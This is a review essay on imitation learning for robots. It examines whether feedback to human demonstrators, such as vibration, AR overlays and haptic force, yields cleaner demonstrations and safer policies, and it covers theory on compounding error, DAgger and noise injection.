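# Feedback to Human Demonstrators and the Safety of Policies Learned by Imitation

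## What demonstrators are told and what a policy learns from them

Imitation learning, also called learning from demonstration, programs a robot by showing it a task instead of writing down the steps. A person, the demonstrator, performs the task dozens or thousands of times while cameras and sensors record. A learning algorithm then uses the recordings to fit a policy, which is a rule that maps what the robot observes at each moment to what it does next. The approach is now used at industrial scale. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) draws on more than 200,000 hours of collection across more than 20,000 tasks.

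Because the policy copies its data, a robot can learn to rush or wobble from a demonstrator who does. Engineers have therefore begun to give demonstrators instrumented feedback, which is information computed from sensors or models that a person couldn't see or feel from the task alone. For example, a handle vibrates when the hand outruns the robot's top speed, a virtual arm in a headset turns red, or a score out of ten appears after the trial. Most of these systems are meant to make recordings usable and novices productive. Few experiments have tested whether policies trained on the resulting demonstrations also make the robot collide less, press less hard and get out of trouble more often.

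### One demonstration, from the hand to the policy

In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026) gave fifteen participants a task in which a gripper must carry a peg, 130 mm long and 3 mm across, from one vial to another past an obstacle. A run succeeds if the peg ends up in the second vial without leaving a marked workspace or touching the obstacle.

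A recording of one such run, called a demonstration or an episode, is a sequence of observations and actions. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, write it as τ = {(I_t, s_t, a_t)} for t = 1 to T, where I_t is the camera image at time t, s_t the robot's own state (its joint readings, for instance) and a_t the operator's command. In the peg task, the state is only six numbers, the position and orientation of the gripper, and the action is six target velocities. There are no camera images, so the obstacle does not appear in the data. A policy can learn to steer around the place where the obstacle stood, but it would keep doing so if someone moved the obstacle.

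Demonstrators can produce such a sequence by teleoperation, driving the real robot by remote control. Their commands are the actions, and the robot's measured state is the observation. Because the robot has physically made the movement, it is known to be capable of it. Teleoperation requires a robot for every demonstrator, however, and it introduces delay. Maniformer adds up the delays from command transmission, processing, the response of the slowest body part that the task needs, and the video link back to the operator. In its simulated test, 200 ms of extra delay doubled the mean time to reach a 2 cm target, from about 13 to 26 seconds. An operator who sees an overshoot late also corrects it late, and the recording includes the overshoot, the pause and the correction.

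The alternative is to record with no robot present. The demonstrator holds a gripper built like the robot's, wears tracked gloves, or works with bare hands while wearing a headset, as in *ARMADA* (Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues, 2024). Collection is then not limited by the supply of robots, but nobody has issued any commands, so someone has to reconstruct the actions afterwards. *RUMI* (Avdiu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) describes two simple methods: treat a later pose as the current action, or use the movement from each pose to the next. With the second method, if the peg moves 4 mm to the left between two frames, the action is "4 mm left". Takahashi and colleagues instead let the robot follow random paths around the workspace, log its commands and the resulting poses, and train a network to infer the command from the change of pose. They then apply the network to a person's hand movements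 to estimate the missing commands.

A hand can make movements that no command could get the robot to reproduce. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ARCap* that people move faster than the robot can follow, and the robot, being a different size, hits things that the person's arm cleared. A demonstrator may flick the peg round the obstacle and leave a clean recording of a movement the robot cannot make.

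Behavior cloning is then ordinary supervised learning. It selects the policy π that minimizes the sum of |π(s_t) − a_t| over all recorded steps, so that its commands lie close to the demonstrator's. For the peg, Takahashi and colleagues fit a five-layer network to one person's thirty demonstrations. The network outputs eight steps of commands at a time, and the controller blends the overlapping predictions. The sum has no term for the obstacle, so an error of a given size adds the same amount in open air as it does a few millimeters from a collision. Any caution the policy shows therefore has to come from the data.

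A policy learns from the states that demonstrators visited, but when the robot runs alone, its own commands determine where it goes. If one command is off by a millimeter, the next pose is slightly unlike any in the recordings, so the network's output there is a little less reliable and the following command is likely to be off by more. This growth of mistakes is called compounding error. Policies trained on peg recordings made without feedback drifted gradually off the demonstrated path and failed all 150 of their trials. Takahashi and colleagues think the drift likely began with bad action estimates for movements the robot could not reproduce.

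The demonstration distribution is how often each state, and each action in that state, appears in the recordings. Coverage is how fully the recordings include the states the policy will encounter, with correct actions for them. A thousand clean passes that all clear the obstacle by 50 mm provide no coverage of the strip right beside it.

### Kinds of feedback

Concurrent feedback comes during a movement, and delayed feedback, which motor learning papers call terminal feedback, comes after it ends. Feedback can also summarize a run of trials, as a daily error rate would. Takahashi and colleagues propose something close to this, a display that compares the latest motion with earlier ones.

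Their peg experiment used concurrent and delayed feedback, both based on the same feasibility score. The network described above estimates the command for each step of the person's path, and a second network predicts where that command would take the robot. Each of the six pose components is scored as exp(−gap/σ), where the gap is the difference between the predicted pose and the person's pose, and a larger constant σ reduces the penalty for a given gap. The average of the six scores lies between 0 and 1. A perfect match gives 1, and a gap of σ in every component gives about 0.37. Two motors in the handle start to vibrate when the average falls to 0.3, and vibrate harder as it falls further. After the motion, a screen shows the path colored by the same score. The score doesn't account for the obstacle, so a path that nearly touches it can score as well as one that stays far away.

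Motor learning researchers also distinguish feedback about the outcome, called knowledge of results, from feedback about the movement that led to it, called knowledge of performance. The systematic review *The Role of Augmented Feedback on Motor Learning* gives the example of a golf lesson, where the player might be told that the ball went into the right rough (a result) or that the backswing was short (a fact about the movement). *Perception, assessment, and coaching*, a review of rehabilitation technology, classes completion, repetition counts and overall scores as feedback on results, and joint alignment, deviation from the path and smoothness as feedback on movement. It describes movement feedback as more informative in theory but reports little controlled evidence comparing the two. In the peg example, a demonstrator who is told only the result, "it touched the obstacle", has to work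 out why, while feedback on the movement, such as "the gripper dropped too early", also identifies what to correct.

Demonstrators can receive the same information through vibration, force, a visual overlay, a score or written text. Force differs somewhat from the others because it also pushes back on the hand. When the remote gripper in the teleoperation mode of Avdiu and colleagues meets an object, a small servo locks the operator's handle, and any further squeeze becomes a force command. *HapticWorld* (2026), in which operators recorded demonstrations inside a simulator trained on real robot data, gives some idea of what happens without such resistance. With the torque feedback off, operators could not feel contact and pressed harder or more softly than in any of the real data. Policies trained on their whiteboard-wiping demonstrations succeeded in 5 of 20 real trials, compared with 19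 of 20 with the feedback on. The simulator probably accounts for part of that gap, because its predictions degrade when an operator presses beyond the range it was trained on.

Overlays differ in how much correction they leave to the demonstrator. In *FeasibleCap*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) mount a phone on a hand-held gripper and draw a ghost of the robot arm on its screen in green, yellow or red. They store each frame's color alongside the recording but don't alter the recorded motion, so the overlay can affect the motion only if the demonstrator responds to it. In *ARMimic* (2025), by contrast, the virtual robot stops following the hand when there is a collision or the speed is too high, and the software returns the robot to its last valid pose, so the demonstrator doesn't have to guide it back.

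| System | Timing | Channel | What the feedback is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahashi and colleagues | Concurrent and delayed | Vibration; colored path on a screen | Whether the robot could reproduce the movement |
| Chen and colleagues | Concurrent | Virtual robot, flashing frame, vibration | Camera view, speed, collision with the scanned scene |
| Yin and colleagues | Concurrent | Colored ghost arm, vibration | Reach, joint speed, the arm colliding with itself |
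| *ARMimic* | Concurrent | Virtual robot that turns red and stops | Collision, excess speed |
| Avdiu and colleagues | Concurrent | Virtual robot, locking handle, vibration | Reachable poses, contact, grip force |
| *HapticWorld* | Concurrent | Torque | Contact force |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Delayed | Score from 0 to 10, written advice | Task progress and quality of movement |

Demonstrators may also receive feedback before recording starts. For example, a novice practices with the warnings on, and a trainer switches them off before collecting data. The feedback can then change the data only through what the demonstrator has learned. Motor learning researchers check for this learning with a retention test, which tests the skill later with the feedback removed. They speak of dependence when performance drops because the feedback is gone. Feedback that stays on during recording only has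 to work during the movement, so it needs no lasting effect.

The two uses overlap in practice. Narayanan and colleagues gave novices written advice after each recorded episode. The advice could no longer change that episode, but it could improve the next. Operators also improve through practice alone. The Maniformer team followed six operators over five to seven weeks of continuous collection, during which their output rose from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030. Unless an experiment controls for practice, comparing recordings from before and after feedback was introduced will overstate the effect of the feedback.

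### Safety as a margin

"Safe" here means something an observer can count or measure. A collision is contact with anything the robot should not touch. Excess force is contact force above a stated limit in newtons. Maniformer reports a peak of 120.5 N when a robot opened a door under stiff position control and 34.6 N under a more compliant controller, so a limit of 50 N would count only the first as excess force. Leaving the workspace means crossing its geometric boundary. Recovery is action that returns the system from a failed or nearly failed state to one from which the task can go on safely. It can be measured by putting the policy in failed or nearly failed states, or waiting until it reaches them, and counting how often it recovers within a set time.

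Demonstrations without a violation can still come close to one, which a count of violations misses. Let the margin m(s) be the distance from state s to the nearest violation. If the peg is 6 mm from the obstacle and 40 mm inside the edge of the workspace, then m(s) = 6 mm; at contact it is zero. A near-miss state is one with 0 < m(s) < δ, where the investigator chooses the threshold δ. The peg is in a near-miss state if δ = 10 mm but not if δ = 5 mm. Force limits need a separate margin in newtons, unless every margin is expressed as a fraction of its limit so that they can be compared.

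δ should reflect how fast things move. Yin and colleagues cap their robot at 0.25 m/s when it replays a recording, and at that speed it travels 25 mm during a response that takes a tenth of a second. Distance alone also can't distinguish a peg moving away from the obstacle from one about to hit it, which is a reason to record velocity along with the margin.

Some feedback systems already use a δ, though they don't call it that. The ghost arm of Yin and colleagues turns yellow when any joint passes 80% of its maximum speed and red above 100%, so its near-miss band for speed is the last fifth of the range. Collisions have no yellow band, but a 2 cm buffer around the parts of the arm makes red appear before contact. This check covers only the arm hitting itself, so the peg could pass through the obstacle without a change of color. Narayanan and colleagues measure how much of an episode a command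 spends within a set distance of its minimum or maximum. In one episode their system flagged, the robot passed an object from one hand to the other and delivered it with both arms stretched almost to their joint limits, which a record of task success alone would have counted as a good episode.

It is hard to predict how a warning will affect the near-miss states in demonstrations. For example, a handle might vibrate whenever the peg comes within 10 mm of the obstacle. One demonstrator drifts to 6 mm, feels the vibration and steers out again, so the recording contains a recovery. Another finds the vibration tiresome and passes the obstacle at 50 mm from then on, so those recordings contain no recoveries. Both responses are sensible, but they shift the demonstration distribution in different directions, and a policy trained on one demonstrator's recordings will lack examples of the other's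 behavior.

Developers of feedback systems, including Chen and colleagues, expect warnings to produce cleaner demonstrations that a robot can execute without collisions, and so a safer policy. Critics of clean data reply that a demonstrator who never errs never shows the robot how to recover from an error. Motor learning research supports judging feedback instead by what the demonstrator can still do without it. In a grip-force task, *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning* (Akizuki, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2025) found that the group with concurrent feedback made the smallest errors in practice and the largest a week later without it. Others would leave the demonstrator alone and either repair the equipment, as the Maniformer team recommends, or discard poor demonstrations after recording, which improved the trained policies in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality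 Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026).

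## The view that feedback makes demonstrations cleaner and policies safer

Proponents of feedback during recording argue that demonstrators don't know how the robot would have to move to copy them. Someone lifting a ball over a box by hand can see the box, but not how far the robot's elbow would swing out or which joint would reach the end of its range, so even a careful novice can record a motion that the robot cannot perform.

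Nechyporenko and colleagues measured how often that happens. Fifteen people pulled tissues from a box, dropped a soft toy into a carton and pushed a cloth across a table, while software converted their hand movements into joint angles for a pair of small robot arms. When the real arms replayed the recordings, 3 of 225 worked if people had recorded them with no view of the robot, and 160 of 225 worked if people had seen a live virtual robot. The comparison somewhat overstates the display's benefit, because everyone recorded without it first and had more practice by the second set. The instructions also changed, from moving naturally to steering the virtual robot.

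Yin and colleagues object to letting people record freely and discarding whatever the robot can't replay. They consider this inefficient, because nobody learns of a fault until the robot has replayed the motion, and they argue that it loses valuable recordings. Tosses, for example, run close to the robot's joint-speed limits, so a small difference in speed determines whether the robot can follow, and many fail on replay. Yin and colleagues think such borderline motions matter most for a robust policy. A demonstrator who gets a warning can slow the toss slightly so that the robot can replay it. In their tests, warnings raised replay success and reduced the share of infeasible frames, with the largest gains on tossing.

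### What ARCap shows the demonstrator

Chen and colleagues' system, ARCap, combines several warnings. The demonstrator wears a virtual-reality headset with a depth camera on top, and gloves that measure fingertip positions. Controllers attached to the gloves track the wrists, and a laptop in a backpack stores the data.

Before recording, the demonstrator places a virtual robot arm at a fixed spot in the room. As the demonstrator's hand moves, software calculates the joint angles that would bring the robot's hand to the same place (inverse kinematics), and the headset draws the arm in that posture. The virtual arm cannot exceed the real arm's joint speeds, and its gripper can take up to a second to respond because the real gripper accepts only one command a second. If the demonstrator moves too fast, the virtual hand falls behind theirs and a rectangular frame in the display turns yellow.

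The frame also marks the depth camera's field of view, which is smaller than the demonstrator's view through the headset. If the demonstrator's hands are outside the frame, the recording lacks the images a policy would need.

To detect collisions, the software compares the virtual arm with a scan of the room that the user makes beforehand. When the arm touches something in the scan, the frame blinks blue and the controller on the glove vibrates. Chen and colleagues added the vibration because people judge depth poorly through the headset's cameras and couldn't keep the virtual arm clear of objects just by watching it. The scan is static, so it doesn't account for objects that move afterwards; *ARMimic* detects collisions without a prior scan. ARCap's warning also starts only at contact, so a demonstrator whose virtual elbow passes a centimeter from a shelf gets no warning. The feedback therefore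 discourages collisions but doesn't directly discourage near misses.

Twenty people, half of them with no experience of collecting robot data, tried ARCap and an earlier portable system called DexCap, which gives no feedback. They used a four-fingered robot hand to move a tennis ball past obstacles, and a two-finger gripper to attach a Lego block. For each task they made three recordings from each of three starting arrangements, which the robot then replayed. Replay success was over 40% higher with ARCap, and the rate at which the scene stayed in view was over 60% higher. The visibility result shows little more than that people can keep their hands inside a frame they can see. Replay success is more informative because the real robot has to finish the task. Chen and colleagues found that the warnings often prevented failures from collisions, joint limits and closing the gripper too quickly.

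### Do the policies improve as well?

For the obstacle task, Chen and colleagues themselves recorded 30 minutes of data with each system and trained a policy on each set. Over 20 trials, the ARCap policy succeeded 70% of the time and the DexCap policy 25%. The paper's text gives this as a 35% higher success rate, but its table shows a gap of 45 percentage points. The ARCap policy never collided in these trials, but 20 trials are too few to rule out an appreciable collision rate. They also pooled 30 minutes of recordings from first-time users in the study. The resulting ARCap policy succeeded 60% of the time from three fixed starting arrangements, while the DexCap policy failed every time.

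On a longer task, stacking three Lego blocks, policies trained on an hour of ARCap data completed the whole tower in 40% of attempts, while policies trained on an hour of DexCap data never completed it.

These differences are large, but the systems differ in more than feedback. DexCap's camera is mounted on the chest, while ARCap's follows the head, and the two track the wrists with different hardware. A better view or more accurate tracking could improve a policy even if the demonstrator ignored every warning. ARCap's users can also delete a recording after a severe violation, so some of the benefit may come from discarding bad demonstrations instead of making better ones.

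*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) is mainly about training people before they collect data, but it also compares two groups that used the same equipment. One group of ten novices recorded with ARCap's warnings switched on, and the other group of ten practiced and recorded without them. Each person made 30 recordings per task to train their own policy, and the robot attempted the task ten times with each policy. An attempt failed if the robot collided, made unsafe contact, left the workspace or lost the object.

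The warnings made little difference. Average success at lifting a prism was 20% with warnings and 15% without. For lifting a cube, it was 27% with warnings and 25% without, and for placing two objects in a bowl in order, it was zero in both groups. Sun and colleagues report no statistical test comparing the two groups.

ARCap might help less here than in the original experiment for three reasons. The group without warnings still saw a virtual gripper at their fingertips, so they already had part of ARCap's feedback. Sun and colleagues also replayed the demonstrations on the real robot to check that they worked before training on them, which screens out many of the motions that the warnings are meant to prevent. And these tasks had no obstacles. Warnings may help a lot in clutter, or when nobody screens the data, and very little otherwise. If so, replaying recordings and dropping the failures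 could provide part of the same benefit, though it would take up robot time, which Yin and colleagues complain about.

### Feeling how hard the robot presses

Feedback can also help people who are already operating a real robot. They can judge its reach and speed more easily, but contact force is hard to see. Cuan, Okamura and Khansari (2022), in *Leveraging Haptic Feedback to Improve Data Quality and Quantity*, studied the effects of haptic feedback on both real-world recordings and the policy trained on them, which they believe nobody had done before. Nine professional operators used a hand-held controller to make a mobile robot press down a latch handle and push a door open. They stood behind the robot and could see the door directly.

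A sensor in the robot's wrist measured the contact force F, which determined how strongly the controller vibrated. Below 2 N the operator felt no vibration. Between 2 and 24 N the amplitude, in units of gravitational acceleration, was 1.76 × 9F/255, which reaches about 1.49 just below 24 N. At 24 N it jumped to the controller's maximum of 1.76. According to the instructions, a much stronger buzz meant that operators were exceeding the robot's safe force and should back away.

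Each operator worked one day with vibration and one day without, in random order. Their success rate was 9.5% higher with vibration. Experience from the first day raised it by only 3%, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference.

Cuan and colleagues then cleaned the data heavily. They dropped three operators who repeatedly ignored instructions and removed every failed episode. They also removed episodes that lasted longer than 20 seconds, those in which the gripper had hit the door, and those in which the operator had pulled the handle up instead of pressing it down. They kept 36% of what the nine operators had recorded with vibration and 30% of what they had recorded without it, a difference that matches the 6% gain in throughput they report. Before training, they cut the larger datasets down to the size of the smaller ones so that a policy couldn't do better merely by having more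 examples.

The policies received camera images but no force readings. Cuan and colleagues tested them 20 times on each door, and half the doors were new to the policy. Vibration made almost no difference on doors hinged on the right (79% success against 78%). The policy trained on vibration data did 24% better on doors hinged on the left, which the operators, all right-handed, found harder. The gain was 10% for policies trained on both kinds of door and averaged 11% over all trials.

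That average depends mainly on the left-door result, which is weaker than it looks. When Cuan and colleagues ran the policies in simulation to pick the best versions, the left-door policy without vibration scored slightly higher than the one with it (91.2% against 87.5%). They also trained only one model for each condition, so luck in training could explain some of the difference on real doors.

Failures and collisions with the door had already been removed from both datasets, so the advantage can't come simply from having fewer bad episodes. The successful episodes must also have differed, perhaps because the operators pressed more gently or approached the handle more consistently. The wrist sensor could have helped to settle this, but the published results don't compare contact forces for either the operators or the policies. The operators were explicitly warned about excess force, but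 it is unknown whether the robot later used less of it.

### Clearance and coverage

Bilal, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of AR-Based Real-Time Feedback System for Kinesthetic Robot Teaching*, measured how close the demonstrations came to danger. In kinesthetic teaching, the demonstrator holds the robot arm and moves it through the task. As in teleoperation, the robot can reach every recorded posture, but a novice watching the gripper may push a joint to its limit or fold the arm toward itself.

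Their headset drew a colored arc on any joint within 30 degrees of its limit. It also highlighted the two closest parts of the arm as they approached each other, and displayed a shape at the gripper that shrank as the posture left the arm less freedom to move. The headset hid all three cues while the arm was far from these problems, because people in an earlier focus group had worried about clutter in the display.

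Thirty-six novices taught the robot to put a block in a hole. Twelve had the overlay, twelve had playback, and twelve had both. With playback, participants watched the robot reproduce their first three demonstrations before they gave three more. The study therefore compares the overlay with another form of feedback and has no group without feedback. Everyone then taught a second task, pouring from a bottle, with neither the overlay nor playback.

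On the block task, the gap between the closest parts of the arm averaged 9.9 cm with the overlay and 8.2 cm with playback. On the pouring task, it averaged 10.7 cm for people who had used the overlay and 12.4 cm for people who had used playback. Bilal and colleagues conclude that overlay users went on teaching more safely after the overlay was removed. Those users completed 83% of their pouring demonstrations, against 49% in the playback group, but they kept a smaller gap. Ten centimeters is a comfortable gap, so the difference may not matter in practice, though it means that a higher success rate can come with a smaller safety margin.

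Bilal and colleagues also trained a policy on each person's successful demonstrations. On the block task, 8 of 12 policies worked in the overlay group and 9 of 12 in each of the other groups. On the pouring task, 11 worked in the overlay group, 10 in the group that got both kinds of feedback, and 8 in the playback group. The pouring result favors the overlay, but chance could easily produce a difference of three policies out of twelve (Fisher's exact test on 11 against 8 gives p of about 0.3).

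Feedback can also widen the range of motions people demonstrate, although the kinds described so far, which tell people what to avoid, might narrow it. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used feedback to tell people where the robot still needed examples. The robot had to draw a path through a maze on a whiteboard to a target, starting from any of 56 points, without touching an obstacle or leaving the workspace.

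The novice gave one demonstration, and the robot learned from it and tried every starting point. Software then scored each region by how far from the target the learned path ended, how many of its points lay inside an obstacle, and how many lay outside the workspace. It converted the score into entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and a headset showed the novice where entropy was highest. The novice gave the next demonstration from there, and the cycle repeated until the robot succeeded from at least 90% of the starting points.

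After three rounds of guided training, the 24 participants taught the robot without guidance. Before training, the median participant had given six or seven demonstrations, many from the middle of the starting zone. Afterward, the median was four, mostly from the corners. The robot still succeeded from about the same share of starting points. Sakr and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing that share by the number of demonstrations. Efficiency rose by 140% to 164% on the same maze and by up to 198% on a reversed one.

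So guidance preserved coverage with less data but didn't widen it. That is still a useful answer to the worry about narrowing, because the trained demonstrators spread their examples out. However, this coverage is of starting positions, not near-miss states.

The entropy map might help with this because it depends on what the robot did under the learned policy, including where it hit things, whereas ARCap and the overlay compare the demonstrator's motion with the robot's limits. A version that scored states along the path as well as starting points could direct demonstrators to the places where the policy performs badly.

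### From clean demonstrations to a safe policy

One argument that cleaner recordings make a policy safer uses the margin m(s). Suppose that every demonstrated state has a margin of at least M, and that the robot, on its own, never strays farther than e from some demonstrated state. Straying by e reduces the margin by at most e, so the robot always has a margin of at least M − e and cannot collide if e is smaller than M. If the demonstrations clear an obstacle by 20 mm, a policy that strays by 15 mm still clears it by at least 5 mm, but one that strays by 25 mm may hit it.

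Collision warnings might increase M. Warnings about speed and reach might reduce e, because the policy would no longer learn from commands that fail to produce the recorded movement. Takahashi and colleagues, for instance, got their best policies from demonstrations made with feedback through both sight and touch. But clean data alone does not bound e. If errors compound, the robot keeps moving away from the demonstrated states, and a larger margin only delays the collision.

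Demonstrations free of collisions and unreachable poses can still produce a poor policy, as Sun and colleagues found in simulation. They scripted successful demonstrations of grasping an object, all of which would have passed a check for those two faults. When the 30 demonstrations in a dataset shared a similar path, grasp angle and timing, the policies succeeded in 87.5% of attempts. Success fell to 10% when the path varied, and to 2.5% when the angle or the timing varied. People may not vary in the ways the scripts did, and more than 30 demonstrations might have helped. Still, consistency made a large difference in this experiment, and warnings about reach, speed or collision improve consistency only by chance.

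The studies with human demonstrators mostly count safety as one part of success:

| Study | What a successful attempt required | Safety results for the policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Completing the task | No collisions with ARCap; no count for DexCap |
| Sun and colleagues | Completing the task with no collision, unsafe contact or exit from the workspace | None |
| Cuan and colleagues | Door open within a minute, no lingering contact, no detached fingers or error state | None |
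| Bilal and colleagues | Completing the task without a collision | None; clearances are for demonstrations |
| Sakr and colleagues | Reaching the target without touching an obstacle or leaving the workspace | None |

In a success rate of this kind, a robot that stops in mid-air and one that sweeps a box off the table count equally as failures. The obstacle task in the ARCap experiment comes closest to separating the two. The ARCap policy failed in 6 of 20 trials, and none of those failures involved a collision. The DexCap policy failed in 15 of 20, and anywhere from none to all of those failures could have involved one.

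## The view that removing a demonstrator's errors removes the data needed for recovery

If a warning stops a demonstrator from drifting toward an obstacle, the recording will not include the correction that would have followed. A policy trained on such recordings may copy ordinary movements more accurately and still be more dangerous, because the data contain no examples of how to recover when it drifts toward an obstacle itself.

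Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed this in two video games. In one, a policy learned from a human expert to steer a kart around a track floating in space. Further expert laps did not reduce its falls, because most laps were alike and contained little information about recovering from mistakes. In the other, a policy learned Super Mario Bros. from a near-perfect planning program, which always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The learned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the program had never demonstrated a jump from that position.

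### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell published the standard analysis in 2010, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the intuition behind it. Suppose a task takes T steps, and the robot's policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε in any state that the demonstrator would visit. Each step on which the robot does the wrong thing adds 1 to the loss.

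For the first mistake to come at step t, the policy must be right t − 1 times and then wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). This is never more than ε. In the worst case the robot then leaves the demonstrated states for good, so that step and all the later ones go wrong, at a cost of T − t + 1. Multiplying the two and adding over all possible values of t gives

expected cost ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2,

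or roughly εT²/2. With one mistake per thousand steps, the exact expected cost is about 4.9 bad steps in a task of 100 steps and 18.8 in a task of 200. If the robot could put every mistake right by the next step, those figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. Ross and Bagnell's general bound on the extra cost is εT², and for some problems the cost really does grow with the square of T.

The square comes from assuming that the robot never recovers. Ross and colleagues replace this assumption with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small if the action knocks a peg slightly off its path, but dropping the peg out of reach may ruin every remaining step. If the policy errs at a rate ε, its extra cost is at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to T when u stays small. But this ε is the error rate in the states that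 the policy itself reaches, and ordinary demonstrations contain few of those states.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a procedure for collecting the missing examples. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains a policy on the demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the expert gives the correct action for each state it visits. The algorithm adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. In the kart game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 steering examples. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell off after fifteen. The policy trained only on the expert's own laps kept falling off no matter how many laps it was trained on.

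Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) point out in *DART* that giving the corrections DAgger needs can be tedious for people, and that a half-trained policy may drive a physical robot into dangerous states. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, a learner that can query an expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot do better than behavior cloning. That proof relies on a specially constructed problem, so it does not contradict the kart result.

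### When longer tasks carry no extra penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty for long tasks can vanish without any corrections. This requires a policy that assigns probabilities to actions and is trained to minimize log loss, which means maximizing the probability of the demonstrator's actions. One of the policies available to the algorithm must match the demonstrator exactly. The policy must apply the same learned rule throughout the task instead of a separate rule for each step. The total reward for an episode must also stay between 0 and a fixed R, however long the episode lasts.

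If the demonstrator also always acts the same way in the same state, the policy's expected shortfall is on the order of R log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. T does not appear in this expression. Roughly, this is because a single disagreement anywhere in an episode is enough to rule out a candidate, so longer demonstrations rule out more of them. With enough demonstrations, the remaining policy is unlikely to depart from the demonstrator at any point in a new episode, so it rarely needs to recover. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not increase the shortfall.

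This result and Sun and colleagues' simulation both support feedback that makes demonstrators more consistent. In the simulation, policies learned far better from uniform demonstrations. If a policy copies well enough to stay on course, the lack of recovery examples matters little.

Two of the conditions fit human demonstrators and robots badly, though. People vary what they do from one run to the next, and Foster and colleagues show that when the demonstrator varies and every step carries its own reward, the cost can again grow with the square of T unless a condition similar to a small u holds. Robot commands are also continuous. A policy can press exactly the right button in a game, but if it commands 20.1 mm/s where the demonstrator commanded 20.0, it has departed from the demonstration. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*,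 Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) consider this kind of analysis ill-suited to continuous control because no realistic amount of data produces the exact agreement it needs.

### Unstable dynamics and noisy demonstrations

Tiny departures matter if the physics of the task magnifies them. Zhang and colleagues call a system stable if the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially. Two runs that start a distance d apart and receive the same commands are then at most Cρ^(t−1)d apart at step t, where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a gap of 10 mm shrinks to about 1.2 mm or less in 20 steps. In an unstable system the gap can grow. At 5% per step, 1 mm would become about 130 mm after 100 steps.

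A skilled demonstrator can keep an unstable system under control, as when someone balances a stick on their palm. The better they balance it, the less it tips, and the less a recording shows about how they would respond if it tipped further. Many different rules for catching the stick would fit the same recording.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved a formal version of this difficulty in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, and Zhang and colleagues restate the result for unstable dynamics. For any learning algorithm that trains only on the expert's own trajectories, there is some problem on which the learned policy's error when it runs alone exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with T. The expert in that problem is smooth and can recover from disturbances. No change of network or training loss can prevent this,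 so the data have to change.

Simchowitz and colleagues found the same exponential growth with stable dynamics when policies are simple and smooth, but a more complex policy or sufficiently "spread" expert data can avoid it. Feedback could remove that spread if it led every demonstrator to follow nearly the same path.

These are worst-case results, and an ordinary robot arm may be far from the worst case. Developers often have the policy set a target position for the gripper while a fast low-level controller moves it there, which makes small deviations shrink on their own. For stable systems of this kind, Zhang and colleagues prove that clean expert data can be enough if the robot carries out sequences of commands without using new observations in between (action chunking). The sequences must be long enough, and the learned policy must also satisfy a stability condition. In their simulations,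 chunking greatly improved performance on a tool-hanging task with such a controller but severely worsened it for a running robot without one. The argument that demonstrations of recovery are indispensable is therefore weaker for a gripper crossing open space than for a task in which small errors grow.

Where the dynamics are unstable, Zhang and colleagues propose making some of the recordings with software that adds a small random amount to each of the expert's commands before the robot executes it, but stores the original command. The noise keeps pushing the robot slightly off course, so the data include the expert's responses. Storing the original commands matters because training on the noisy ones was catastrophic for the simulated runner at a high noise level. The dataset also needs undisturbed recordings, because noise shifts the whole path and a policy trained only on disturbed runs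 can keep an error that further training doesn't remove.

When the training data is an even mix of the two kinds of recording, the policy's squared deviation from the expert's path, summed over the task, is at most a constant times T/σ² times its error on the training data, where σ is the size of the noise. This bound grows linearly with T instead of exponentially. Larger noise gives a better guarantee, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the system is.

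The theorem assumes that the expert's command depends only on the current state, that the policy observes this state, and that the expert can bring the system back after a disturbance. The physics, the expert and the learned policy must all be smooth. Contact between a gripper and a table isn't smooth because the force jumps when they touch, so the guarantee doesn't cover the moments when a robot might press too hard. The simulations also used trained policies as experts, and these don't tire or change their behavior when the robot starts to shake.

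Laskey and colleagues had already tested noise with human demonstrators. Their method, DART, estimates how far the policy's commands differ from the demonstrator's and adds noise of about that size to the demonstrator's commands, so that the demonstrator practices correcting errors the robot is likely to make. It then collects more data, retrains the policy and adjusts the noise. Four people used DART to teach a Toyota robot to reach an object in clutter by pushing other things aside, and the resulting policies performed 62% better on average than those trained with behavior cloning. On a simulated humanoid, the noise lowered the demonstrator's score by only 5% during training, whereas the policies that DAgger ran to collect data scored 80% below the demonstrator. Noise can therefore produce examples of recovery without letting a poor policy control the robot. DART's analysis assumes that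 the noise doesn't change how the demonstrator acts, and it predicts no benefit if the policy could copy the demonstrator perfectly given enough data.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) later tested noise in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They had a scripted expert demonstrate how to pick up a table leg, insert it and screw it in, and varied the amount of noise and the share of clean recordings. Moderate settings raised success both when the robot looked again after every command and when it executed eight or more commands at a time. Too much noise, too little noise or too few clean recordings lowered success.

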